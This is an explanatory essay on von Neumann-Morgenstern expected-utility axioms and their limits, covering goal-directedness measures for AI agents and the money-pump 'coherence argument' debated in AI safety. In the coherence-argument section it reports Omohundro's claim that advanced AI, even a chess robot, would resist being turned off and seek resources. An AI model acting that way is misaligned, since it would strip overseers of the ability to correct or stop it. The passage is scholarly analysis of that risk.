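# Von Neumann-Morgenstern coherence and its limits in biological and artificial agents

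## What does it mean for an agent to be coherent?

Von Neumann-Morgenstern coherence is a standard of consistency for choices under risk, where outcomes are uncertain but their probabilities are known. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out a short list of conditions on preferences. They showed that anyone who meets them behaves as if maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the numbers that a utility function assigns to possible outcomes. Economists have used the result to model consumers, philosophers to define rational choice, and some people in AI safety to forecast how very capable machines will behave. Ordinary people do not meet the conditions, and how close other animals and AI systems come is an empirical question.

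"Agent" here means anything that chooses, whether a person, a bee or a program.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

The theory starts with a set of possible final outcomes. A lottery assigns a probability to each one. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), which states the theory in a form that lets a computer check every step of the proof, defines a lottery as a function p that gives each outcome x a number p(x) of at least 0, with all the numbers adding up to 1. If the outcomes are a car, some cash and a holiday, then (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is a lottery with a 20% chance of the car. A certain outcome is also a lottery, which gives that outcome a probability of 1.

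Lotteries can also be combined into new lotteries. Suppose a weighted coin selects the lottery (0.7, 0.3, 0) with probability 0.6 or (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with probability 0.4, and the agent then plays the selected lottery. The overall probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the theory treats this two-stage gamble as identical to a one-stage gamble with the same probabilities. An agent that enjoys the suspense of a second draw violates this assumption, unless the descriptions of the outcomes include the suspense.

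L ≽ M means that the agent considers lottery L at least as good as lottery M. The agent strictly prefers L (L ≻ M) when L ≽ M holds and M ≽ L does not, and it is indifferent (L ~ M) when both hold. The four VNM axioms are conditions on this relation.

Completeness requires that the agent can compare everything:

for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.

A graduate with job offers from a law firm and an orchestra may violate the completeness axiom. She prefers neither job, but she is not indifferent, because adding a hundred pounds to the law salary would not make her prefer the law job. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. How demanding the axiom is depends on what a preference is. Some economists equate preference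 with choice, and for them completeness holds automatically because the agent has to pick something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent may not have made that judgement.

Transitivity rules out circles:

if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.

A car buyer might compare the first car with the second on speed alone, the second with the third on safety alone, and the third with the first on looks alone. He could then prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. These preferences leave him open to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to him but together leave him worse off by his own preferences.

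Continuity says, roughly, that everything has its price in risk:

if L ≽ M ≽ N, then there is a probability p at which M ~ pL + (1−p)N.

Here pL + (1−p)N is the mixture that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. The axiom excludes an agent who would not accept even a tiny chance of some terrible outcome for a modest gain. Many people believe they would refuse any gamble between dying and winning ten dollars. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

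Independence has caused the most trouble. Take any third lottery N and any p above 0 and up to 1:

L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N.

Under the independence axiom, whatever two options share should make no difference to the choice between them. Someone who prefers tea to coffee violates the axiom if she asks for coffee on learning that a coin toss will decide whether she gets her drink or nothing. Many people do something close to this with money, as the French economist Maurice Allais showed in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the agent draws one of 100 numbered tickets. The safe option pays $2400 whatever the ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2400 on the rest. Many people choose the safe option. If the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is then cut to nothing in both options, many of the same people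 switch to the risky one. This switch violates independence because the cut was the same for both options.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) states the independence axiom in both directions. A one-way version requires only that an agent who ranks L at least as high as M rank their mixtures with a third option the same way. The two-way version also requires the converse. An agent might prefer escape to certain ruin but be indifferent between escape and any gamble with some chance of escape. Its preferences satisfy the one-way version but violate the two-way version. A sure escape is equivalent to a 50-50 gamble between escape and escape, so it shares one half with a 50-50 gamble between ruin and escape. Because the agent is indifferent between these two options, the two-way axiom requires it to rank ruin as high as escape, though it prefers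 escape.

### From preferences to numbers

The theorem is an "if and only if". An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that for every pair of lotteries

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = Σ p(x)·u(x).

EU(L) is the expected utility of L, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. An agent that meets the condition is VNM-coherent.

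It is easy to show that anyone who ranks lotteries by their average utility obeys the axioms, because numbers are completely and transitively ordered and because a component shared by two averages cancels when we compare them. The more surprising result is the converse, that anyone who obeys the axioms ranks lotteries as if by average utility. The proof shows how to construct the utilities from the agent's preferences.

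The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with three holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0. To place Bangkok, imagine a gamble between the other two, and raise the chance of Cardiff until you are indifferent between the gamble and a sure trip to Bangkok. Continuity guarantees that such a point exists. If you become indifferent at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

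You can now use these numbers to work out choices you haven't yet considered. Suppose X is an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, and Y is a 60% chance of Bangkok and a 40% chance of Amsterdam. You rank Bangkok equal to a 75% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, so by independence you should be indifferent to replacing Bangkok in Y with that gamble. Y then gives a 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. X gives a 50% chance of Cardiff, so you should choose X. The general proof works the same way. Every lottery, however many prizes it has, is equivalent to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. The agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

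We chose 0 and 1 for the ends arbitrarily. We could have given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, which would put Bangkok at 4, three quarters of the way up. The new scale is u′ = 4u + 1. On it X is worth 3 and Y is worth 2.8, so X still wins. A positive affine change, meaning one of the form u′ = a·u + b with a positive, preserves every choice, and no other kind of change is guaranteed to. Taking square roots, for example, keeps the three cities in the same order, but it raises Bangkok to about 0.87 and Y to about 0.52, so Y now beats X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares utility to temperature, since Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their zero and the size of a degree. No outcome therefore has an absolute utility, and one agent's 0.75 cannot be compared with another's. Li's code verifies that a utility function exists and that it is unique up to this kind of rescaling.

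The method also doesn't need a best outcome. If some fourth holiday is better than Cardiff, and you are indifferent between a sure trip to Cardiff and an even chance of the fourth holiday or Amsterdam, then the fourth holiday has a utility of 2. You can keep extending the scale upwards in this way as long as there are better outcomes to add.

### What the theorem leaves open

The axioms do not restrict what an agent values. A coherent agent can care about its own comfort, about strangers, or about the number of blue cars in Lisbon. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which argues against making preferences the basis for aligning AI with human values, counts this lack of restriction as a weakness of expected utility theory as a guide to conduct. The criticism is fair if someone offers the theory as a complete account of good choice, but the mathematical theorem is not such an account.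 We would learn very little about whether to trust a machine from a proof that it is coherent.

The theorem also does not explain how an agent makes its choices. A utility function can describe those choices even if the agent never consults or computes one. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits this objection to several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda. The objection rests on the fact that the same choices fit other descriptions. For example, an agent that ranks lotteries by the cube of their expected utility chooses exactly as an expected-utility maximiser does, so we cannot tell from its preferences which description is true. The theorem is compatible both with the view of some decision theorists that utility corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire, and with the view of others that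 it is only a convenient summary of preferences.

Coherence alone is not evidence of intelligence, let alone ambition, because a very simple device can be coherent. Suppose a thermostat-like device faces two outcomes, the room at 20 degrees or at some other temperature, and always picks the setting more likely to produce 20 degrees. If the first outcome has a utility of 1 and the second 0, the device ranks every lottery by its probability of producing 20 degrees, and such a ranking satisfies all four axioms. The mechanism might be a strip of metal that bends with heat and closes a switch, with no utilities stored anywhere.

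The theorem states what follows if an agent satisfies the axioms, but it does not establish that any person, animal or machine satisfies them. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* stresses this because people in AI safety often make the further claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms. The essay argues that the usual support for this prediction, the money-pump argument, needs substantive assumptions that a theorem does not.

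Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. He treated an agent that would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow as believing that rain is more likely. If the agent's preferences among such bets satisfy his axioms, they determine a unique set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation.

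### Three kinds of limit

The term "bounded coherence" has no settled definition. When applied to the ways real agents fall short of the von Neumann-Morgenstern ideal, it conflates at least three things that can occur separately: bounded utility, satiable goals and limited consistency.

An agent has bounded utility if its utilities all lie between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling. Suppose that the utility of x dollars is x/(1+x). One dollar then has a utility of 0.5, nine dollars 0.9 and ninety-nine dollars 0.99. This agent always wants more money and obeys all the axioms, but no sum has a utility as high as 1. It therefore prefers nine dollars for certain to a 90% chance of any sum, however large, with nothing otherwise. If there are finitely many outcomes, utility always has a ceiling, because some outcome must have the highest utility. A ceiling becomes a substantive assumption when there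 is no best outcome, and it matters most when a single lottery can have infinitely many prizes.

A satiable goal is one that an agent can meet in full, after which more of the same good adds nothing or does harm. Suppose a traveller in a desert can use only four litres of water but values each additional dollar equally. Her utility is the number of litres, up to four, plus the number of dollars. Her preferences are consistent and her utility has no upper limit, even though her goal of getting water is satiable. If water were all she cared about, her utility could not exceed 4, so an agent whose goals are all satiable does have an upper limit on its utility. It may still have no lower limit. For example, if a heating controller's utility is minus the square of the error in degrees, its maximum utility is zero, but its utility falls without limit as the error grows.

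Limited consistency is a departure from the axioms themselves, whereas the other two limits concern the shape of the utility function of an agent that may satisfy them all. Consider a trader who wants as much money as possible but ignores any difference of fifty cents or less. He is indifferent between $1.00 and $1.40, and between $1.40 and $1.80, but he prefers $1.80 to $1.00. This breaks transitivity, so no utility function fits him exactly. A utility function equal to the number of dollars comes very close, and it has neither a ceiling nor a point at which he has had enough. Consistency can be limited in range as well as in precision. For example, someone may obey every axiom when betting small sums but have no stable preferences about where to live.

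Distinguishing the three matters when interpreting evidence. An animal that stops eating when full has a satiable goal, which doesn't make it inconsistent. If a language model reverses its choice when someone lists the same options in another order, that is evidence about its consistency, but not about how much of anything it would pursue. The thermostat-like device has the first two limits and is fully coherent.

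These three limits may be defects that natural selection and engineers have so far failed to remove, leaving real agents short of the ideal. But they may instead be the design that both would ordinarily produce, since an agent that knows when it has enough, or that spends no effort on differences too small to matter, is not obviously defective.

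## When does a utility function explain an agent, and when does it only redescribe its behaviour?

To ask whether a real agent's utility has an upper bound, we must first attribute a utility function to the agent. This is too easy, because any object's behaviour fits some utility function.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for finding such a function. Start with the agent's policy, the rule that fixes what it does after every possible history of observations and actions. Then let

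U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent collects 1 at every step and any other policy collects less, so the agent maximises U.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it twitches once a second for ten seconds, and let U be the number of twitches in a history. This robot gets a utility of 10, while one that twitched nine times and then picked up a dropped cup would get 9. Ranking lotteries over whole histories by their expected U satisfies all four VNM axioms, so the axioms allow this utility function even under uncertainty. But saying that the robot wants to twitch adds nothing to the observation that it twitches.

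The objection does not refute the VNM theorem. The theorem is about an agent's ranking of all lotteries, but someone watching the robot learns only which history happened. Shah points out that in a deterministic world, the axioms about probability have nothing to apply to. Only transitivity remains, and we can satisfy it by ranking the actual history above the rest.

Redescribing the outcomes can make even circular preferences fit a utility function. No utility function over the three cars fits the earlier car buyer with circular preferences, because it would need u(1) > u(2) > u(3) > u(1). But we could count "the first car when the second was the alternative" and "the first car when the third was the alternative" as different outcomes, and do the same for the other two cars. There are then six outcomes, and each appears in only one of his three choices. His choices maximise a utility function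 that assigns 1 to the three outcomes he picks and 0 to the three he rejects.

An essay from AI Impacts, a research group, describes goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A twitching robot doesn't behave this way but can still be modelled as a maximiser, so being able to model something as a maximiser does not show that it has goals. A reply to Shah, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, calls this argument technically sound but holds that he misses a connection between coherence and goals. Shah argues that a twitching robot isn't necessarily too stupid to matter, because it could contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but this is a fact about builders that doesn't follow from the axioms.

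### Ruling out the trivial functions

The obvious remedy is to restrict what utility can depend on. If only the cars count as outcomes, the car buyer is inconsistent after all. For the robot, we might let utility depend only on where the other objects in the room are. A function that gives every arrangement the same utility still fits the twitching, but it fits every other behaviour too and so predicts nothing. A function that gives 1 to the present arrangement and 0 to all others also fits the twitching, but it wrongly predicts that the robot will put back a cup that someone has moved.

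People care about how things come about. A climber who wants to reach the summit on foot and a tourist who would happily take a helicopter may want the same final state of the world, in which case a utility function restricted to states can't distinguish their preferences. Shah accepts that the VNM theorem is more informative about states than about histories. But he thinks that utility over states alone leaves out things we care about, and he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility would be defined this way.

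Another remedy is to require the utility function to be much simpler than the behaviour. Shah's U fails this test because writing it down means writing down the whole policy. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a contrasting example, the network that chose moves for the go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at go" takes one line. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below the setting" is about as short as "keep the room near the setting".

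The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, though, and some goals are complicated. A woman who cares about her children, her work, her friends and a local woodland may need a very long utility function, but we wouldn't conclude that she has no aims. The comparison can also make goal-based explanations look shorter than they are. "It wants to win at go" predicts a move only when combined with the rules of go and some way of finding good moves, so a fair comparison has to count their length too.

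We could instead test whether the function predicts choices in new situations. If a mouse turns left every day towards cheese on the left, "it wants cheese" and "it likes turning left" fit equally well until someone moves the cheese. A function built from the mouse's past movements, in the style of Shah's U, predicts nothing about a maze the mouse has never seen.

This test is hard to interpret because a failed prediction has several possible explanations. A mouse that still turns left may not want cheese, or it may have a blocked nose. It may have wanted cheese only in the old maze, in which case the function was right for a limited range of situations and the failure is evidence of limited consistency.

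### Noise

Real agents often choose differently when they face the same options twice, so a single reversal can't refute a utility function. But if we can attribute every choice that conflicts with the function to noise, then no choice can refute it.

A random utility model makes the noise explicit. The agent has one fixed set of utilities, and its inconsistent choices come from random disturbances. A common version, the Boltzmann rule, makes the probability of choosing A over B

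P(A, B) = exp(βu(A)) / [exp(βu(A)) + exp(βu(B))].

When β is 0, the agent chooses either option with equal probability. As β grows, it picks the better option more reliably, and it makes most of its mistakes when the options are close in utility. Under the alternative ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a best option with probability 1 − ε, however much better it is than the others.

Both rules imply a condition called strong stochastic transitivity:

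if P(A, B) ≥ ½ and P(B, C) ≥ ½, then P(A, C) is at least as large as the larger of the two.

Suppose an agent chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Any model that combines one set of utilities with independent noise of the same kind on every option predicts that the agent will choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The ε-greedy rule predicts exactly 80%. The Boltzmann rule predicts about 94%, because the two odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1. If the agent chooses A over C only 60% of the time, all these models are wrong.

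The breach has to be unlikely to arise by chance. If the true rate were 80%, A would still win six or fewer of ten trials about 12% of the time. Sixty wins in a hundred would be much harder to dismiss, because 60% is five standard errors below 80%.

The noise also has to be similar across options. Suppose an agent knows A and B well but can barely judge C. Their utilities are 1.2, 0 and −1, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for A and B but 10 for C. The agent then chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 54% of the time, but A over C only 59% of the time. It violates the condition even though it has a single ranking. Passing the test is weak evidence of a goal, because an agent that decides everything by coin toss has a rate of 50% for every pair and also passes.

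### Measuring goal-directedness

Two groups have turned these ideas into formal measures. Both start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that we are justified in treating something as having goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues compute the probability that a system is an agent, which they describe by what it optimises, as opposed to a device, which they describe by how it reacts to inputs. They start at even odds and update on the observed behaviour:

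P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

M_agent is the probability of the behaviour averaged over possible goals, and M_device is its probability averaged over possible reaction rules. In the general theory, each extra bit in the description of a goal or rule halves its weight, so a utility function tailored to the behaviour, such as Shah's U, gets very little weight.

They tried a simplified version on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, pursued with ε-greedy noise. The possible devices reacted only to their last move and the cell in front of them. The scores below measure how badly each description predicted the movement, so lower is better. A one-point difference means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

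| Movement | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The slow route shows that a system can count as an agent without acting optimally. The random walk shows a weakness in the method, which gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device although neither description predicts its movement well. The verdict also depends on which goals the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Agents with one permanent goal scored 92.1 and devices scored 64.5 (lower is better), so the triangle looked like a device. Allowing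 the agent's goal to change occasionally cut its score to 30.3 and reversed the verdict.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better a goal predicts an agent's behaviour than uniform guessing does. For a given utility function, they find the most random policy that achieves each level of success open to the agent. These policies range from the worst possible to the best possible and involve no assumptions beyond the goal. For a single decision, they are the Boltzmann policies with different values of β. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the average log-probability that the best-fitting policy gives to the agent's actions, minus the log-probability under uniform guessing.

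In one example, a mouse moves towards cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility +1 and not getting it has utility −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, which also predicts 80%. The average log-probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative and MEG measures how well the utility function predicts movement either towards the cheese or away from it. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, and the score is zero if the agent cannot affect what the utility depends on.

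The triviality objection returns when utility can depend on the agent's own actions, since every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goals over other variables, such as states of the environment. The score depends heavily on which variables the researcher chooses, and a low score may only mean that the researcher left out the one the agent cares about. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them into different parts of the environment.

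A further problem appeared when they computed optimal policies for a small grid in which the target region covered between one and four squares. As the region grew, the score for the true goal fell, because more policies did well at it. When the researchers let the algorithm search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest target squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares in particular.

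Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this kind of ambiguity is pervasive. For example, a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They also show that adding a second mouse, whose choices depend on the first one's, can make the calculation intractable. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that the measures only show how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but a researcher who has stated the outcomes, the candidate goals and the noise can still test objectively whether the model predicts the next choice.

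More recently, Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate an agent's lack of interest from its lack of ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, they compare an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means performance no better than random. An agent that builds a poor tower because it measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it does its best with those measurements. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the agent's capabilities.

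Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, test a language model's behaviour in new situations and also examine its internal representations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square on grids of various sizes. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if it was pursuing the goal square. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. A utility function that values only the goal square does not explain these errors, and neither does random noise, because most of them were towards the key.

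They then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. This is better evidence than behaviour alone, but the model may not use the information that a probe can read. To show that it does, researchers would have to alter the internal map and see whether the moves changed to match.

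### A working standard

A utility function represents an agent faithfully to the extent that it is compact, predicts choices that were not used to fit it, and is connected to what the agent does when it acts.

Compactness means that the utility function, together with the planning method and noise model it needs, is shorter than the list of reactions it replaces. For prediction, researchers have to fix the outcomes and the noise model before they look at the new choices, and the function has to predict those choices better than simpler explanations such as habit. A connection means that some part of the agent plays the role the function describes, so that changing that part changes the agent's choices in the way the function predicts. A thermostat meets this condition without storing any utilities, because turning its dial from 20 to 22 degrees changes the temperature it brings about. Shah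 himself expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function would have to be relatively simple.

Faithfulness in this sense comes in degrees and applies to a stated range of situations. A function might predict a bee's choices among flowers but not where it will nest. A function that has an upper limit, or that describes a goal the agent can fully meet, can be just as faithful as one that doesn't. Researchers can use records of choices, whether from bees or from language models, to establish that a function is compact and predictive, but they usually have to intervene on the mechanism to find the connection.

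## Does an agent lose anything by violating the axioms?

Researchers need to observe an agent to test a utility function. But some people in AI safety predict that advanced agents will be VNM-coherent before observing them. They reason that an agent that violates the axioms will throw away things it values.

### The coherence argument

The argument goes back to *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) tried to derive expected utility maximisation from a lack of vulnerabilities, meaning situations in which a system loses resources and gets nothing in return. In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), he applied this idea to machines that improve themselves. In his view, every such machine would keep removing its own vulnerabilities and end up as the same kind of rational economic agent, whether it started as a neural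 network, an evolutionary algorithm, a theorem-prover or something else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, gave the best-known version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Set out in steps, the coherence argument is:

1. An agent that does not maximise the expected value of any utility function is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which are plans that are worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
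2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced artificial agents will behave as if maximising expected utility.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales remarks that this argument is strikingly simple for one about systems nobody has yet built. Whether it holds may matter a lot, since Omohundro (2008) used the same economic theory to argue that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources, unless its designers took special precautions.

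The usual support for the first premise is a set of money pumps, each aimed at agents that violate a particular axiom.

### Pumping a cycle

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) describes a professor in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much better. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, he prefers the full professorship at $5,000 to the associate professorship. The dean charges him $20 for each swap, from full to assistant to associate and back to full. The professor ends up with his original contract and is $60 poorer.

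An intelligent person can have preferences like these. Gustafsson also describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes. To eat less sugar, she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three to one.

The professor loses money because he considers each offer on its own. Suppose he knows all three offers in advance, and only the last one has a fee. He can use backward induction, predicting his last choice first and working back. At the third offer, he would pay $20 to swap the associate post for the full one. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him a full professor and $20 poorer. He prefers the assistant post to that, so he would refuse the second offer. He accepts the first offer, becomes an assistant professor and pays nothing.

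Gustafsson gets around this by putting the fee first. The professor holds the full professorship, and the dean offers to close the matter for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer him the associate post, and if he refuses that, the assistant post. The professor knows that at the last offer he would take the assistant post over the full professorship. At the middle offer he would therefore be choosing between associate and assistant, and would take the associate post. Refusing to pay now means becoming an associate professor, and he prefers a full professorship minus $20. Because he looks ahead, he pays for a post he could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. A longer version costs him over $1,000,000, if adding a small sum such as a penny to every option doesn't change his preferences.

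The professor could avoid being pumped by caring about how he got his post. He might rank "full professor after paying for what was free" below "associate professor". Distinguishing outcomes by their history in this way also made the car buyer's circular choices fit a utility function. Gustafsson replies that we should count outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He argues that it is irrational to care about having been pumped, because the lost opportunity is a sunk cost. He may be right about rationality, but an engineer could still build a machine that cares about sunk costs.

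### Pumping Allais's preferences

Exploiting an agent that violates independence takes a more elaborate scheme. In Yudkowsky's version, a switch is set to A before a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent gets $1 million for certain with the switch at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million with the switch at B. Before the toss, A therefore gives a 50% chance of $1 million, and B gives a 45% chance of $5 million. An agent with preferences like those Allais found pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, the agent prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back.

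Foresight defeats this scheme too, because an agent that expects to move the switch back will leave it alone. Gustafsson has a version that works against agents with foresight. The agent in it has these two preferences:

- It prefers a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- It prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

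A coin toss will give the agent the 11% chance of $1 million on heads and the three-way gamble on tails. After the toss, the agent can pay a fee, say $2, to swap what it has for the option it prefers, and it would do so whether the coin lands heads or tails. Before the toss, it can pay $1 to rule out any later swap.

The agent's overall chances are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing, whether or not it makes the later swaps. Before the toss, it is therefore choosing between paying $1 and paying $2 for the same chances, so it pays $1. If it had refused every trade, it would have had those chances for free.

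Apart from foresight, this argument assumes little more than that an agent prefers to pay a smaller fee when two options give the same chance of each prize. Even Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends Allais's preferences as rational, accepts a stronger principle.

### Pumping a preferential gap

The graduate with offers from a law firm and an orchestra violates completeness. Suppose a few hundred pounds either way would not settle her choice. Let A be the law job with a £300 joining bonus, A− the same job with a £200 bonus, and B the orchestra job. She prefers A to A−, but has preferential gaps between A and B and between A− and B.

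She starts with A. A recruiter offers her B in exchange, and she may accept, because she does not prefer A to B. The recruiter then offers her A− in exchange for B, and again she may accept. If she does, she has A− instead of A and has lost £100.

But nothing in her preferences forces her to accept. She might keep B, in which case the recruiter has only swapped one job for another. Gustafsson agrees that this scheme is not a reliable way to exploit anyone, and he constructs one that is meant to force the loss. Adapted to the graduate, who still holds the law job with £300, it has four steps:

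1. She can take the law job with £200 and stop.
2. If she refused, she can take the law job with £100 and stop.
3. If she refused again, she can take the orchestra job and stop.
4. If she refused a third time, she chooses between her original law job with £300 and the orchestra job with £100 less pay.

At the fourth step she has no preference, so she might choose the worse-paid orchestra job. At the third step, refusing might therefore leave her with that job and can't lead to anything she prefers to the orchestra job at full pay, so a cautious agent accepts. At the second step she is in effect choosing between the law job with £100 and the orchestra job, and she might choose either. At the first step, refusing might leave her with the law job and only £100, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the law job with £200. So she accepts £200 when she could have had £300 by refusing every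 offer.

This reasoning assumes that she is cautious in the way described and that only the options she can still reach should affect her choice. The second assumption, called decision-tree separability, implies that having just turned down the orchestra job at full pay should not affect her choice at the fourth step.

### How much depends on completeness

The argument about preferential gaps is important because several of Gustafsson's other arguments work only for agents with complete preferences.

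| Condition | Does the argument for it presuppose completeness? |
|---|---|
| No cycles of strict preference | No |
| No cycles that mix strict preference and indifference | No |
| Completeness | No |
| Transitivity | Yes |
| Independence, in the weaker form that rules out Allais's preferences | No |
| Independence, in the form he uses to derive expected utility | Yes, and transitivity |
| Continuity | Yes, and the other axioms |

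He describes the argument for continuity as almost, but not quite, a money-pump argument. If the argument for completeness fails, an agent still has reasons to avoid cyclic preferences and Allais's preferences, but those reasons are too weak to give it a utility function.

### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies the first premise of the coherence argument. People in AI safety often call this premise a theorem, but Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found none that establishes it. The VNM theorem and Savage's theorem don't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but they restrict beliefs, not preferences. Thornley also finds a gap in Omohundro's derivation, which ignores completeness and so treats the absence of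 cycles as if it were transitivity.

The Arbital article *Coherence theorems* uses that name for two kinds of result. The first kind would show that an incoherent agent must be executing dominated strategies. The second shows that an agent whose preferences or beliefs are consistent in certain ways fits a certain mathematical structure. Only the first kind would support the coherence argument. Yudkowsky notes that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs.

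Rohin Shah replied to Thornley with a theorem. Suppose that for any two situations an agent has a price, positive or negative, that it would pay to move from one to the other. If no circular series of moves costs it money overall, its preferences can't be circular. For example, if it would pay £3 to move from flat A to flat B and £2 to move from B to C, it must demand at least £5 to move from C back to A. Thornley accepts that this is a theorem, but it rules out only cycles, and it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. Shah agrees that completeness needs a separate defence, and the two mainly disagree about whether leaving it out was a serious mistake.

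### A policy that blocks the pump

Thornley argues that no money pump will provide this defence, because an agent with preferential gaps can avoid being exploited by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

Suppose the graduate follows this policy and swaps A for B. When the recruiter offers A−, she keeps B because she remembers turning down A, which she prefers to A−. Keeping B is consistent with her preferences, since she doesn't prefer A− to B. The policy also blocks the four-step scheme. At the fourth step she will not take the worse-paid orchestra job, because she has just turned down the same job at full pay. At the second she will not take the law job with £100, because she has turned it down with £200. She can therefore safely refuse at the first step.

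If she foresees her later options, the policy will never require her to choose something she likes less than an available alternative. Suppose that she turned down A and now has to choose between X and Y. She prefers X to Y, but the policy rules out X because she prefers A to X. By transitivity, she also prefers A to Y, so she would not have given up A if she had foreseen this choice.

Thornley's proof therefore assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades it will face, and can predict its own later choices. Without foresight, the graduate might give up A in the hope of something better and then find only X and Y, both of which the policy would forbid. Thornley answers that we should blame such a loss on her ignorance or poor reasoning, and that it need not mean anything is wrong with her preferences.

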